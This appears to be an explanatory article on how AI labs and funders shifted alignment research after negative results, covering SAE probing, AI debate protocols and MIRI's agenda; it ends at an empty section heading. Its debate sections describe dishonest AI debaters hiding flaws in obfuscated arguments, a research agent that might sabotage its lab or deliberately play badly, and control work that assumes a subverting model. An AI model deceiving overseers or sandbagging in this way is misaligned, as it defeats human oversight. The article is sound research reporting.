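# How AI laboratories and funders reallocated alignment effort after negative results

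## Alignment research effort and the people who direct it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, uses a slightly broader definition, in which an aligned system also avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. The people who direct this research decide which lines of work get its limited supply of researchers, computing power and grant money. A reallocation is a change in how they divide these resources. Some of the best-known reallocations came after researchers found that a leading method did not work as its users had hoped, and the people in charge had to choose whether to continue with it, change it or give it up.

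Researchers pursue many alignment methods at once, largely because they have no agreed way to tell which ones work. The systems that worry them most are more capable than any they can experiment on, so they test methods on proxy tasks, which can be measured today and stand in for the real goal. The UK institute warns that methods which work for today's models may not hold up for later ones. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* described the overall effectiveness of technical safeguards in general as uncertain. It reported significant disagreement about whether they were sufficient and found few shared measures for comparing them.

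Arb Research's yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, sorts the field into research agendas, which are loose clusters of papers and people with similar methods or aims. Its *Methodology* puts the number of agendas at about 70 and the field's growth at around 20% a year. Many of these agendas rest on conflicting assumptions. "Iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's outputs until they look right, depends among other things on progress being smooth and on models finding it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Researchers on "control" instead assume that a model is already trying to subvert its safety measures, and they design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time workers (FTEs) work on iterative alignment, compared with 10 to 50 on unlearning, the removal of dangerous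 knowledge from a model.

*Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes a split between researchers who study how models behave and those who study their internal representations, with little communication between the two camps. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives a reason to keep both. It compared alignment techniques by the conditions under which each would fail. Many of them may well fail under the same conditions, in which case using several at once adds little protection. Methods that work on a model's internal representations had a different pattern of failures from the rest, which is partly why the paper recommends them. A method that does worse than another in a direct comparison can therefore still deserve some funding if it works in cases where the other fails.

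### Who decides where effort goes

Executives at AI companies decide how much computing power a safety team gets. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control systems smarter than people, depended heavily on those decisions. In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this problem over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never got close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between, but the sources said the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. In May 2024, after both the team's leaders left, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources mostly described a team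 with too little influence in the company to get its share of compute, and they did not mention a failed experiment as a cause.

Executives also set reporting lines and move staff. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI's safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese as Vice President of Research and Safety, the second time in less than two years that the company had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Anthropic's chief executive moved staff towards safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said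 that no safety or security incident had prompted the accompanying delay to the company's next model, so a large shift of effort is not by itself evidence that a method failed.

Executives set the budget and headcount, and team leads choose the methods within those limits. In 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, named two main goals, both concerning sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These networks rewrite a model's internal numbers as a few active units out of many, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. Laboratories also differ in their overall strategies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its priorities, treats automating alignment research as a way to speed up the work, and contrasts this with OpenAI's choice to make automation the focus.

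Staff also have some say in what they work on. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", because researchers will work on what they want to. Kahn's account suggests that this freedom is limited, because researchers still need someone else's permission to run large experiments on the questions they choose.

The director of a non-profit decides whom to hire and what to research, and can close a programme without worrying about a product schedule, as the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research have done. But the director also has to raise money, often from grantmakers. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a grant from the UK institute's Alignment Project for its work on an AI system meant to be safe by design.

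Grantmakers steer research mainly by choosing among applicants. A philanthropic funder such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) may publish a request for proposals that names the research it wants to fund. Public institutes do much the same. In its first round, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund stood at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so a company can also direct research outside its own organization.

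The terms of a grant matter as well as its size. In *How to apply*, the UK AI Security Institute asks for proposals that go beyond incremental improvements to existing work, and offers computing credits and expert support alongside cash. It normally pays monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, so a team that lost faith in its method midway would presumably have to agree new milestones before changing course. Funders can also change course. In February 2026 the institute said that applications for the next round would open that summer, but a later notice on its page for *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

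Individual researchers control their own time and can change subject faster than an organisation can. Early in a career, a mentor often influences the choice of subject. MATS, a programme that places junior researchers with established ones, gives its mentors a good deal of influence over what newcomers study. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* records, for instance, that Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested sparse autoencoders in the MATS group of Neel Nanda, who was also working on them at Google DeepMind.

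### Reading a model's internal numbers

Several of the disputed methods examine what happens inside a language model instead of relying on its answers. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. Researchers can record these numbers and look for patterns, such as one that appears when a statement is true.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one such pattern. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

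p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for the text x, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the probe means finding good values for θ and b. This takes little compute because the language model does not change.

Supervised training uses examples labelled with the right answers, such as prompts marked harmful or harmless. Unsupervised training has to find structure in the data without labels. Unsupervised methods appeal to alignment researchers because there is no ground truth for what a model knows, only for what people think they know, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues put it in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023).

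A baseline is a simpler method that researchers compare a new one against. A score of 80% means little if a baseline scores 85%. Farquhar and colleagues used an untrained probe with random weights as a floor and a supervised probe, trained on the correct answers, as a ceiling.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, including some that used jailbreaks, which are phrasings that trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse. They then tested the probes out of distribution, on prompts from other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Such a test checks whether a method has learned the property itself or some accident of the training examples.

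### Negative results

A negative result is a finding that a method fails, or does no better than a simpler one, at a task its users expected it to help with. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method that searches activations for a direction that behaves like truth. Farquhar and colleagues found a plain failure when they tested CCS on film reviews, where it should separate the positive from the negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that a real dataset was unlikely to contain so odd a clue, but they got similar results with a more natural distraction, a character's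 stated opinion of the film.

A method can also do its task reasonably well and still lose to a baseline. In the experiment at Google DeepMind, probes that used about 20 of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) units learned to detect harmful requests, and they worked on new examples of the same kind. On the out-of-distribution test, they did distinctly worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was nearly perfect. Whether researchers discover such a result depends on how hard they look for a strong baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs at several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as detecting poor-quality data. In a post about the work, they describe repeatedly seeing an early gain for SAEs disappear once they had found a strong baseline.

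Some negative results are proofs. CCS trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, and to avoid probabilities near one half. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can satisfy both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. A probe that answered according to whether a question had an even number of letters would get the best possible score, so a good score does not show that a probe has found truth. More data or longer training does not remove this problem. The proof does not establish which property a probe will learn in practice, but the paper's experiments showed that it is often the wrong one.

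One such finding is seldom enough to change a team's direction. Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening but not sufficient on their own to justify a change. They also took into account negative findings from several other groups and the shortage of convincing successes, and they warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. People who rely on published work may also learn of problems late. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* noted that there were surprisingly few published findings that SAEs did not help with practical tasks.

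### Responses and their dates

An organisation that accepts a negative result may stop the work (an exit), do less of it (a reduction), or change the method and carry on (a redesign). The Shallow Review lists agendas known to be inactive under the heading "Graveyard", though an agenda can end up there for reasons other than a negative result. Smith and colleagues made a reduction when they gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment" and kept SAEs as a tool. Researchers have redesigned their work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. The boundaries are blurred, since a reduction becomes an exit if nobody returns to the work.

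Four dates make it possible to compare one case with another. The time between any two of them is a lag.

| Date | What fixes it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First damaging result | Publication of the finding | The researchers may have known for months |
| Acceptance by the method's own users | A public statement from people who built or relied on the method that the finding changes their view | Some users change their minds and never write about it |
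| Announced decision | A post, report or funding notice that work will stop, shrink or change | The decision may be much older than the announcement |
| Visible change in output | New papers, grants or hires on other subjects | Papers already under way keep coming out |

A negative result and the decision that follows it can also be made public on the same date. Smith and colleagues published their negative result, their acceptance of it and their decision in a single post. Measured from that post alone, the lag between result and decision is zero, but the public dates don't show how long the team took to decide. Two of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, so some of the method's users had helped to produce the evidence against it.

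## Debate between AI systems, 2018 to 2026, and its redesign after damaging experiments

Debate is a method for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. It began at OpenAI in 2018. Two years later, a team there found that dishonest debaters could win in a way the team could not block. In 2022, researchers at New York University found that debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Researchers still work on debate in 2026, but under quite different rules.

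### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a zero-sum game between two AI agents, decided by a human judge. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents improve by playing against copies of themselves, as the Go program AlphaZero did, with the judge's verdict replacing the final score. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

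In the paper's example, two agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice argues for Alaska and Bob for Bali. The judge may prefer Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The agents follow one line through a very large tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything that matters about the two places. If both have chosen their best moves, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree. This depends on the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim was true in a particular setting.

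They also gave an argument from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory it takes to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that outputs yes or no. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P, which are the ones a computer can solve quickly. If an agent supplies some evidence x for H to check, the pair can answer questions in the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the answer to question q is yes when

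∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, when Alice has a statement x that survives every possible reply y from Bob. Each extra turn adds another layer. When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes are below one million and how many of those are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks one that is wrong. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The judge does some addition and one primality test instead of a million tests. But Bob has to know which half contains the error in every round. The theorem assumes that both debaters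 have unlimited computing power, so he can always find it.

The paper's only full experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, with the honest agent arguing for the right digit and the liar for a wrong one. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% when six pixels were shown, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when four were shown. Some of this gain came from the format, because the liar had to commit to one digit in advance and the judge then compared two digits instead of ten. In a harder version, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest agent still won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, which is better than the judge's accuracy on random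 pixels. The liar could not misreport a pixel, so the experiment tested misleading selections of evidence but not false statements.

### Obfuscated arguments

Irving hired Beth Barnes, previously research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist (Filan 2021), into OpenAI to try the game with people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano 2020) describes experiments in which human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a human judge who did not know the answer. When the dishonest side found a trick, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. Dishonest debaters avoided giving precise answers, so the researchers introduced a fixed format in which each side states claims and objections and the next round deals with just one of them. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and settled on the meaning later, so the researchers designed a form of cross-examination in which a debater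 can question a copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate has gone.

Researchers then found a tactic that their rules didn't prevent. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The researchers called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with a 100-step argument in which every step must be right for the conclusion to follow, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong. The judge has time to check one step. If the honest debater picks it at random, the judge finds the flaw 1% of the time and otherwise sees a correct step. Training would then reward the dishonest debater in 99 debates out of 100, whereas an honest debater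 who knew where the flaw was would have won all of them.

Repeating the debate helps only slowly. If each debate ends at a random step, it takes 69 debates to have a 50% chance of hitting the flaw and 299 to have a 95% chance, by which time the judge could have checked the whole argument almost three times. Distrusting long arguments doesn't solve the problem either. If an honest debater presents 100 correct steps and the opponent falsely insists that there is a mistake somewhere, the judge sees nearly the same thing as in the debate over the flawed argument, so a rule that rejects the false argument also rejects the true one.

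Some long arguments are less fragile. In a 100-step argument of this kind, the conclusion might be false only if at least 20 steps are wrong. If the conclusion is false, checking one step at random finds an error at least 20% of the time, and checking 14 finds one about 95% of the time. The later redesigns were based on this difference between fragile and robust arguments.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A liar says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of the two statements must be false, but working out which one would be a step toward factoring the number. They did not think this example would fool a judge, because the liar's argument looks so unlike an honest one. They were more worried about the physics questions they were studying, which involved things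 like icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every one of these questions. To do so, they would choose a subclaim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise, argue that it supported the answer, and repeat this many times.

Irving and others had raised the general problem some years earlier as a theoretical possibility. The 2020 experiments showed that people could exploit it frequently, in ordinary language, against opponents who were trying to catch them. Barnes and Christiano, who had worked on the method, wrote in the 2020 post reporting this result that they had no fix. They concluded that a debate could justify trust in an argument only if random checks would be likely to find a flaw, either because the argument was short or because it was robust, and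 they believed that many important decisions had no such argument behind them. They had hoped that debaters could find their way through enormous arguments by examining small parts of them, but now described that hope as overly optimistic.

### Experiments with readers and language models

Other groups ran simpler tests of whether a debate helps a judge answer questions the judge could not answer alone. Much of this work used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The debaters know the passage and the judge has not read it properly, so this gap in information stands in for the gap in ability between people and future AI systems.

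Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University ran two studies in 2022. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people who knew the passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and other people read both. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counter-arguments. Neither format made the readers more accurate, although in the first study, extracts people had selected from the passage did help.

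The next three studies were more encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), also from New York University, tested debates between people in front of a human judge. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one expert who argues for an answer that is right only half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, used models as both debaters and judges, and added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic.

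| Study | Debaters | Judges | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People, in writing | People | Judges who saw no arguments | No gain from one round or from two |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | People | Consultancy | 84% accuracy, against 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | Weaker models; people | Judges with no help | Models 76%, against 48%; people 88%, against 60% |
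| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Language models | Weaker models | Consultancy; judges with no help | Better than consultancy on every task; better than no help where debaters had a text the judge lacked, mixed elsewhere |

These studies differ in several ways, so the reason for the change in results isn't certain. Access to evidence is probably part of it. The debaters in the successful reading experiments could show the judge short quotations from the passage, which can settle questions that a stranger's opinion can't. The benefit of extracts in the first Parrish study fits this explanation. The arguments in the Parrish studies were also short and fixed in advance, while the later debates gave each side more room to respond to the other.

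Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline, because half of the time the judge hears only from someone arguing for the wrong answer. Beating it shows that two opposed experts are better than one unreliable expert. A judge with no adviser is a harder baseline to beat. Debate beat it when the debaters held information that the judge lacked, but Kenton and colleagues got mixed results on tasks where the judge and debaters had the same information and the debaters were simply more capable. Those tasks are closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for.

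Two studies gave some direct support to the 2018 claim about lying. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters, which suggests that persuasion helped the honest side more than the liars. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller improvement with stronger debaters. Neither study dealt with obfuscated arguments. In a question about a story, the honest debater can usually find a passage that proves the liar wrong, but the 2020 problem arises when the honest debater has no such evidence.

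### Doubly-efficient debate, 2023

By 2023 Irving was at Google DeepMind. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, though the dishonest debater still may. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest debater must be able to win with not much more work than it would take to solve the problem honestly, and that the judge must do far less work than that.

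In this model, human judgement is an oracle, a box that answers yes or no to a question without revealing how it decided. Each debater can predict the oracle's answers from what it learned in training. The verifier can consult the real oracle, but each consultation takes a person's time. A debate protocol must be complete and sound. Completeness means that when the right answer is yes, the honest debater who argues for it wins with probability above one half, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that when the right answer is no, a debater who argues for yes wins with probability below one half, whatever strategy it uses.

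The protocols meet these conditions by requiring debaters to write out the full argument. In the example with 100 steps, Alice would have to write out all 100. Bob can predict how a careful person would judge each step, so he finds the bad one and shows it to the judge, who still checks only one step. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that people need to answer only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. They extended the result to human judgements that vary at random, and checked one of their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

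Doubly-efficient debate stops a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw in an argument, but it applies only to problems for which an AI system can produce a complete chain of reasoning that people could in principle check with enough time. Debate in its 2018 form was meant to cover more, because agents would explore a small part of a vast argument and leave the rest unwritten. Barnes and Christiano had already considered having both debaters write out entire proofs and running a checker over them. They had also said that debaters with limited computing power could establish only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly the problems whose answers have proofs of reasonable length that a fast, randomised procedure can check. Doubly-efficient debate covers these problems. It proved that debate could still work on the problems that remained within its reach in 2020, and showed how to do this with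 very little human effort, but it did not restore the broader scope proposed in 2018.

Brown-Cohen (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, went on to discuss extensions of the model and how they relate to the 2020 problem.

### Prover-estimator debate, 2025

The second redesign returned to arguments that debaters explore only in part. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover and breaks claims into subclaims. Bob is the estimator, and he no longer has to find the flaw. He has only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

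1. Alice says whether the answer to the question is yes or no, and Bob gives a probability for yes.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

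Alice gains if she correctly names the direction of Bob's error and loses if she names the wrong one. The amount depends on how large the error is. In the last round, the human judgement determines the error. In earlier rounds, the error is the mismatch between Bob's probability for a claim and what his probabilities for its subclaims imply.

A simplified, single-round version of the 100-step example shows what this achieves. One step is wrong and nobody knows which, so Bob gives every step a 99% chance of being right. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is right, which happens 99 times in 100, Bob's error was 0.01 and she gains that much. If she has hit the flawed step, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

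0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

Bob has admitted that he doesn't know where the flaw is, which would have lost him the debate under the original rules but carries no penalty under the new ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that, for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who can choose probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth.

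If Alice is honest and all 100 steps are right, a dishonest or merely cautious Bob can still give each step a 99% chance of being right. Alice then gains 0.01 whichever step she picks, which is a very weak reward for being correct about the whole argument. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to have a property the paper calls ρ-stability, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from them has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100. The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4.

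The protocol addresses the half of the 2020 problem in which liars win. The other half was that fragile true arguments look the same as fragile false ones, and the protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as the safer error, and they think people should be suspicious of any argument that combines many rough human judgements and fails if one of them is slightly off. That is reasonable for drug trials but harder to accept for computer code or mathematics, where one wrong line can ruin a correct-looking result and a sound argument may have no robust version. An honest prover needs only one stable way of breaking up the problem, but it may be unable to find one.

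An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up. She can use only a few subclaims at a time, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, and each additional subclaim multiplies that factor by eight. Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he must adapt to her during training. The guarantee against dishonest arguments holds on average over many questions, not for each one.

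The first public version of the proof, which was presented as a solution to a known problem, was wrong. According to a footnote in the version dated July 2026, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three of the six authors, found and fixed the mistake. Proofs in this area provide a different kind of evidence from experiments, but they can also contain errors.

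### How much room is left for redesign

Three of these theorists and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in October 2026. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob responds to Alice's breakdown of a claim either by showing that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or by choosing a subclaim to debate next.

Their example is again a claim supported by published papers. Alice says that two thirds of the papers agree with her. If in truth no majority does, she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers, and Bob, sampling at random from the ones she listed as favourable, has a 1 in 4 chance of catching her:

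(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

If she had claimed that 50 of 99 papers supported her, one false report could decide the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50. The new rules let him object to the claim instead of checking every paper. In general, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ in each round, or 1/ρ^d after d rounds, where ρ is the same measure of fragility as in the 2025 protocol.

Honesty is now each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also proved that if the best available breakdown of a question has fragility ρ at every level, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can reliably find a flawed subclaim with fewer than about ρ^d queries. For the chain of 100 steps, this limit again gives the original 1%.

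In 2020, Barnes and Christiano said, based on some human debates and an informal argument, that one could trust only arguments whose flaws random checking would find. A 2026 proof shows that, for problems of this form and with a black-box judge, nothing much better is possible. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption, for instance by using some known structure in how people judge.

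### The safety case and the tests of 2026

By October 2024, Irving had joined the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as chief scientist. The institute's researchers then asked what else would have to be true for debate to make a real system safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system will not cause serious harm in a particular use. The system in question is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four parts: the agent has become good at the debate game; this skill makes it mostly honest; it stays about as honest after deployment; and its working environment can tolerate occasional errors. The protocols above address only the second part. The first depends on training, since an agent could fail to explore better strategies or deliberately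 play badly, and theorems about the best strategy don't help if training never reaches it. The paper presents its argument as a sketch with open problems, not as a safety case that a company could use now.

Several tests in 2026 re-examined the role of the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and over 40 with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debates to 57.61% after them, a statistically significant increase (p = .028). The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy went from 50.56% to 58.43%, but the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so it gives no real support to the claim. Weaker AI models did not improve in the way people did, which matters because human time is expensive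 and the 2018 plan already expected trained models to judge most debates.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about debate on a different task, in which a weak model scores a stronger model's answers to produce a training reward. The weak model scores them either with or without seeing a critic's argument. The paper also cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between overseer and system. All four games became less reliable as the system grew stronger.

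The first worry on the 2018 list was that people would hold on to what they already believed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined how judges' biases affect the outcome of debates. It kept the facts and evidence in each turn fixed and varied the style of reasoning around them. The title of *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, suggests another worry, that debate could fall short even if the debaters are honest.

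It is difficult to say how far tests on current models apply to the systems that debate is meant for. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, in June 2026 that models can keep up adversarial reasoning for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply. Human debaters can continue for hours. Debate may do badly in a test today because the models are weak debaters, or do well because the dishonest ones are not yet skilled enough to obfuscate.

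### The idea and the people who carried it

Irving is the most obvious link between the stages. He co-wrote the 2018 proposal at OpenAI, the 2023 redesign at Google DeepMind, and the 2025 redesign and the safety case at the UK institute. In June 2026 he helped found Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research, with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's alignment team. Work on debate theory seems to have moved with him. It is also easy to move between organisations, because a few people can write a proof without needing a large share of a company's computing power.

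The damaging result led one person involved to redesign debate, and led Christiano and Barnes, the two researchers who reported it, to move to other work. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on other theoretical approaches, and Barnes founded METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Both had started looking for alternatives before they left OpenAI. The 2020 post mentions a method for trusting what a model has learned from data without verifying it by debate, and in 2021 Barnes discussed a related technique with Filan as a supplement to debate.

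Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras continued the theoretical work on debate at Google DeepMind after Irving left, which suggests that debate did not survive only through his loyalty to it. Irving is not an author of Brown-Cohen's October 2026 protocol, and the researchers who corrected the 2025 theorem work at American universities. In a mostly separate line of experiments, Samuel Bowman was an author of the two negative studies in 2022 and of the more positive ones by Michael and by Khan. He found that one format did not work and went on to test a better one. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, he described his agenda as a fork of the older ideas about debate.

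Some of debate's spread owes little to these people. Li and colleagues point to large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a rival method in which expert models work together to resolve a disagreement, and uses debate as its baseline because debate has been the predominant protocol. Debate's use as a baseline is a sign of its influence but does not prove that it works.

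Debate's inventors probably mattered most from 2020 to 2023. The published evidence then consisted of an unfixed flaw and two studies that found no benefit, so an outsider choosing among alignment methods had little reason to pick debate. A team that included one of the inventors kept working on it and proved a theorem. After that, people with no attachment to the original proposal had results they could check, correct and extend, and they did so.

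The 2018 hope that capable debaters could lead a judge to the truth through arguments of almost any size did not hold up in general. In its place, researchers have proofs that debate can work for arguments that are written out in full or are robust to small errors, and experiments in which it helps judges who lack information. Irving does not claim more than that. He told 80,000 Hours of the obfuscated arguments problem, "We don't have a good solution to this problem", a year after he and his co-authors had published a protocol to mitigate it. Resolution treats scalable oversight, which includes debate, as one of several bets, and its founders say that all of them could fail. It has since announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which Resolution says is meant to put rigorous alignment research on "(closer to) even footing" with the leading AI companies.

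## MIRI and Redwood Research end whole programmes, 2018 to 2024

Work on debate continued after bad results partly because theorists at several organisations could take it up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Redwood Research, both non-profits, concentrated on their own programmes and dropped them after losing faith in them. MIRI gave up its main research programme in 2020 and made policy its priority in 2023. Redwood stopped two lines of research between 2022 and 2023.

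### MIRI's new research directions

By MIRI's own account, it has changed course several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that greater intelligence would not bring greater morality. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical study of topics such as how a system can reason about a world that contains the system. MIRI (2017) then announced that it was starting to explore new directions alongside this work.

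MIRI's *2018 Update*, published under the name of its executive director, Nate Soares, outlined these directions. The most ambitious was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting network may work well without anyone understanding how, and MIRI feared that it could also acquire goals its makers never chose. MIRI wanted a method about as widely applicable but transparent by design, even if slower. Its researchers also looked for parts of cognition that they could make transparent, and ran software experiments on particular alignment problems. They wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell.

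MIRI did not publish the technical details. Under a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", it kept results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. Among other reasons, Soares said that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers reported thinking more freely when they didn't have to worry about that. He acknowledged that the policy would deprive MIRI of useful feedback from outside scientists, make hiring harder and leave donors less able to tell whether the work deserved their money.

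Progress was also hard for the researchers themselves to measure. Their aim was "deconfusion", which Soares described as becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and by 20 he had learned the mathematics that explains this. He wanted the same clarity about concepts such as optimisation. But he admitted that the evidence for progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations, and that the new algorithms would not soon perform tasks such as sorting cat pictures.

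### The programme that "largely failed"

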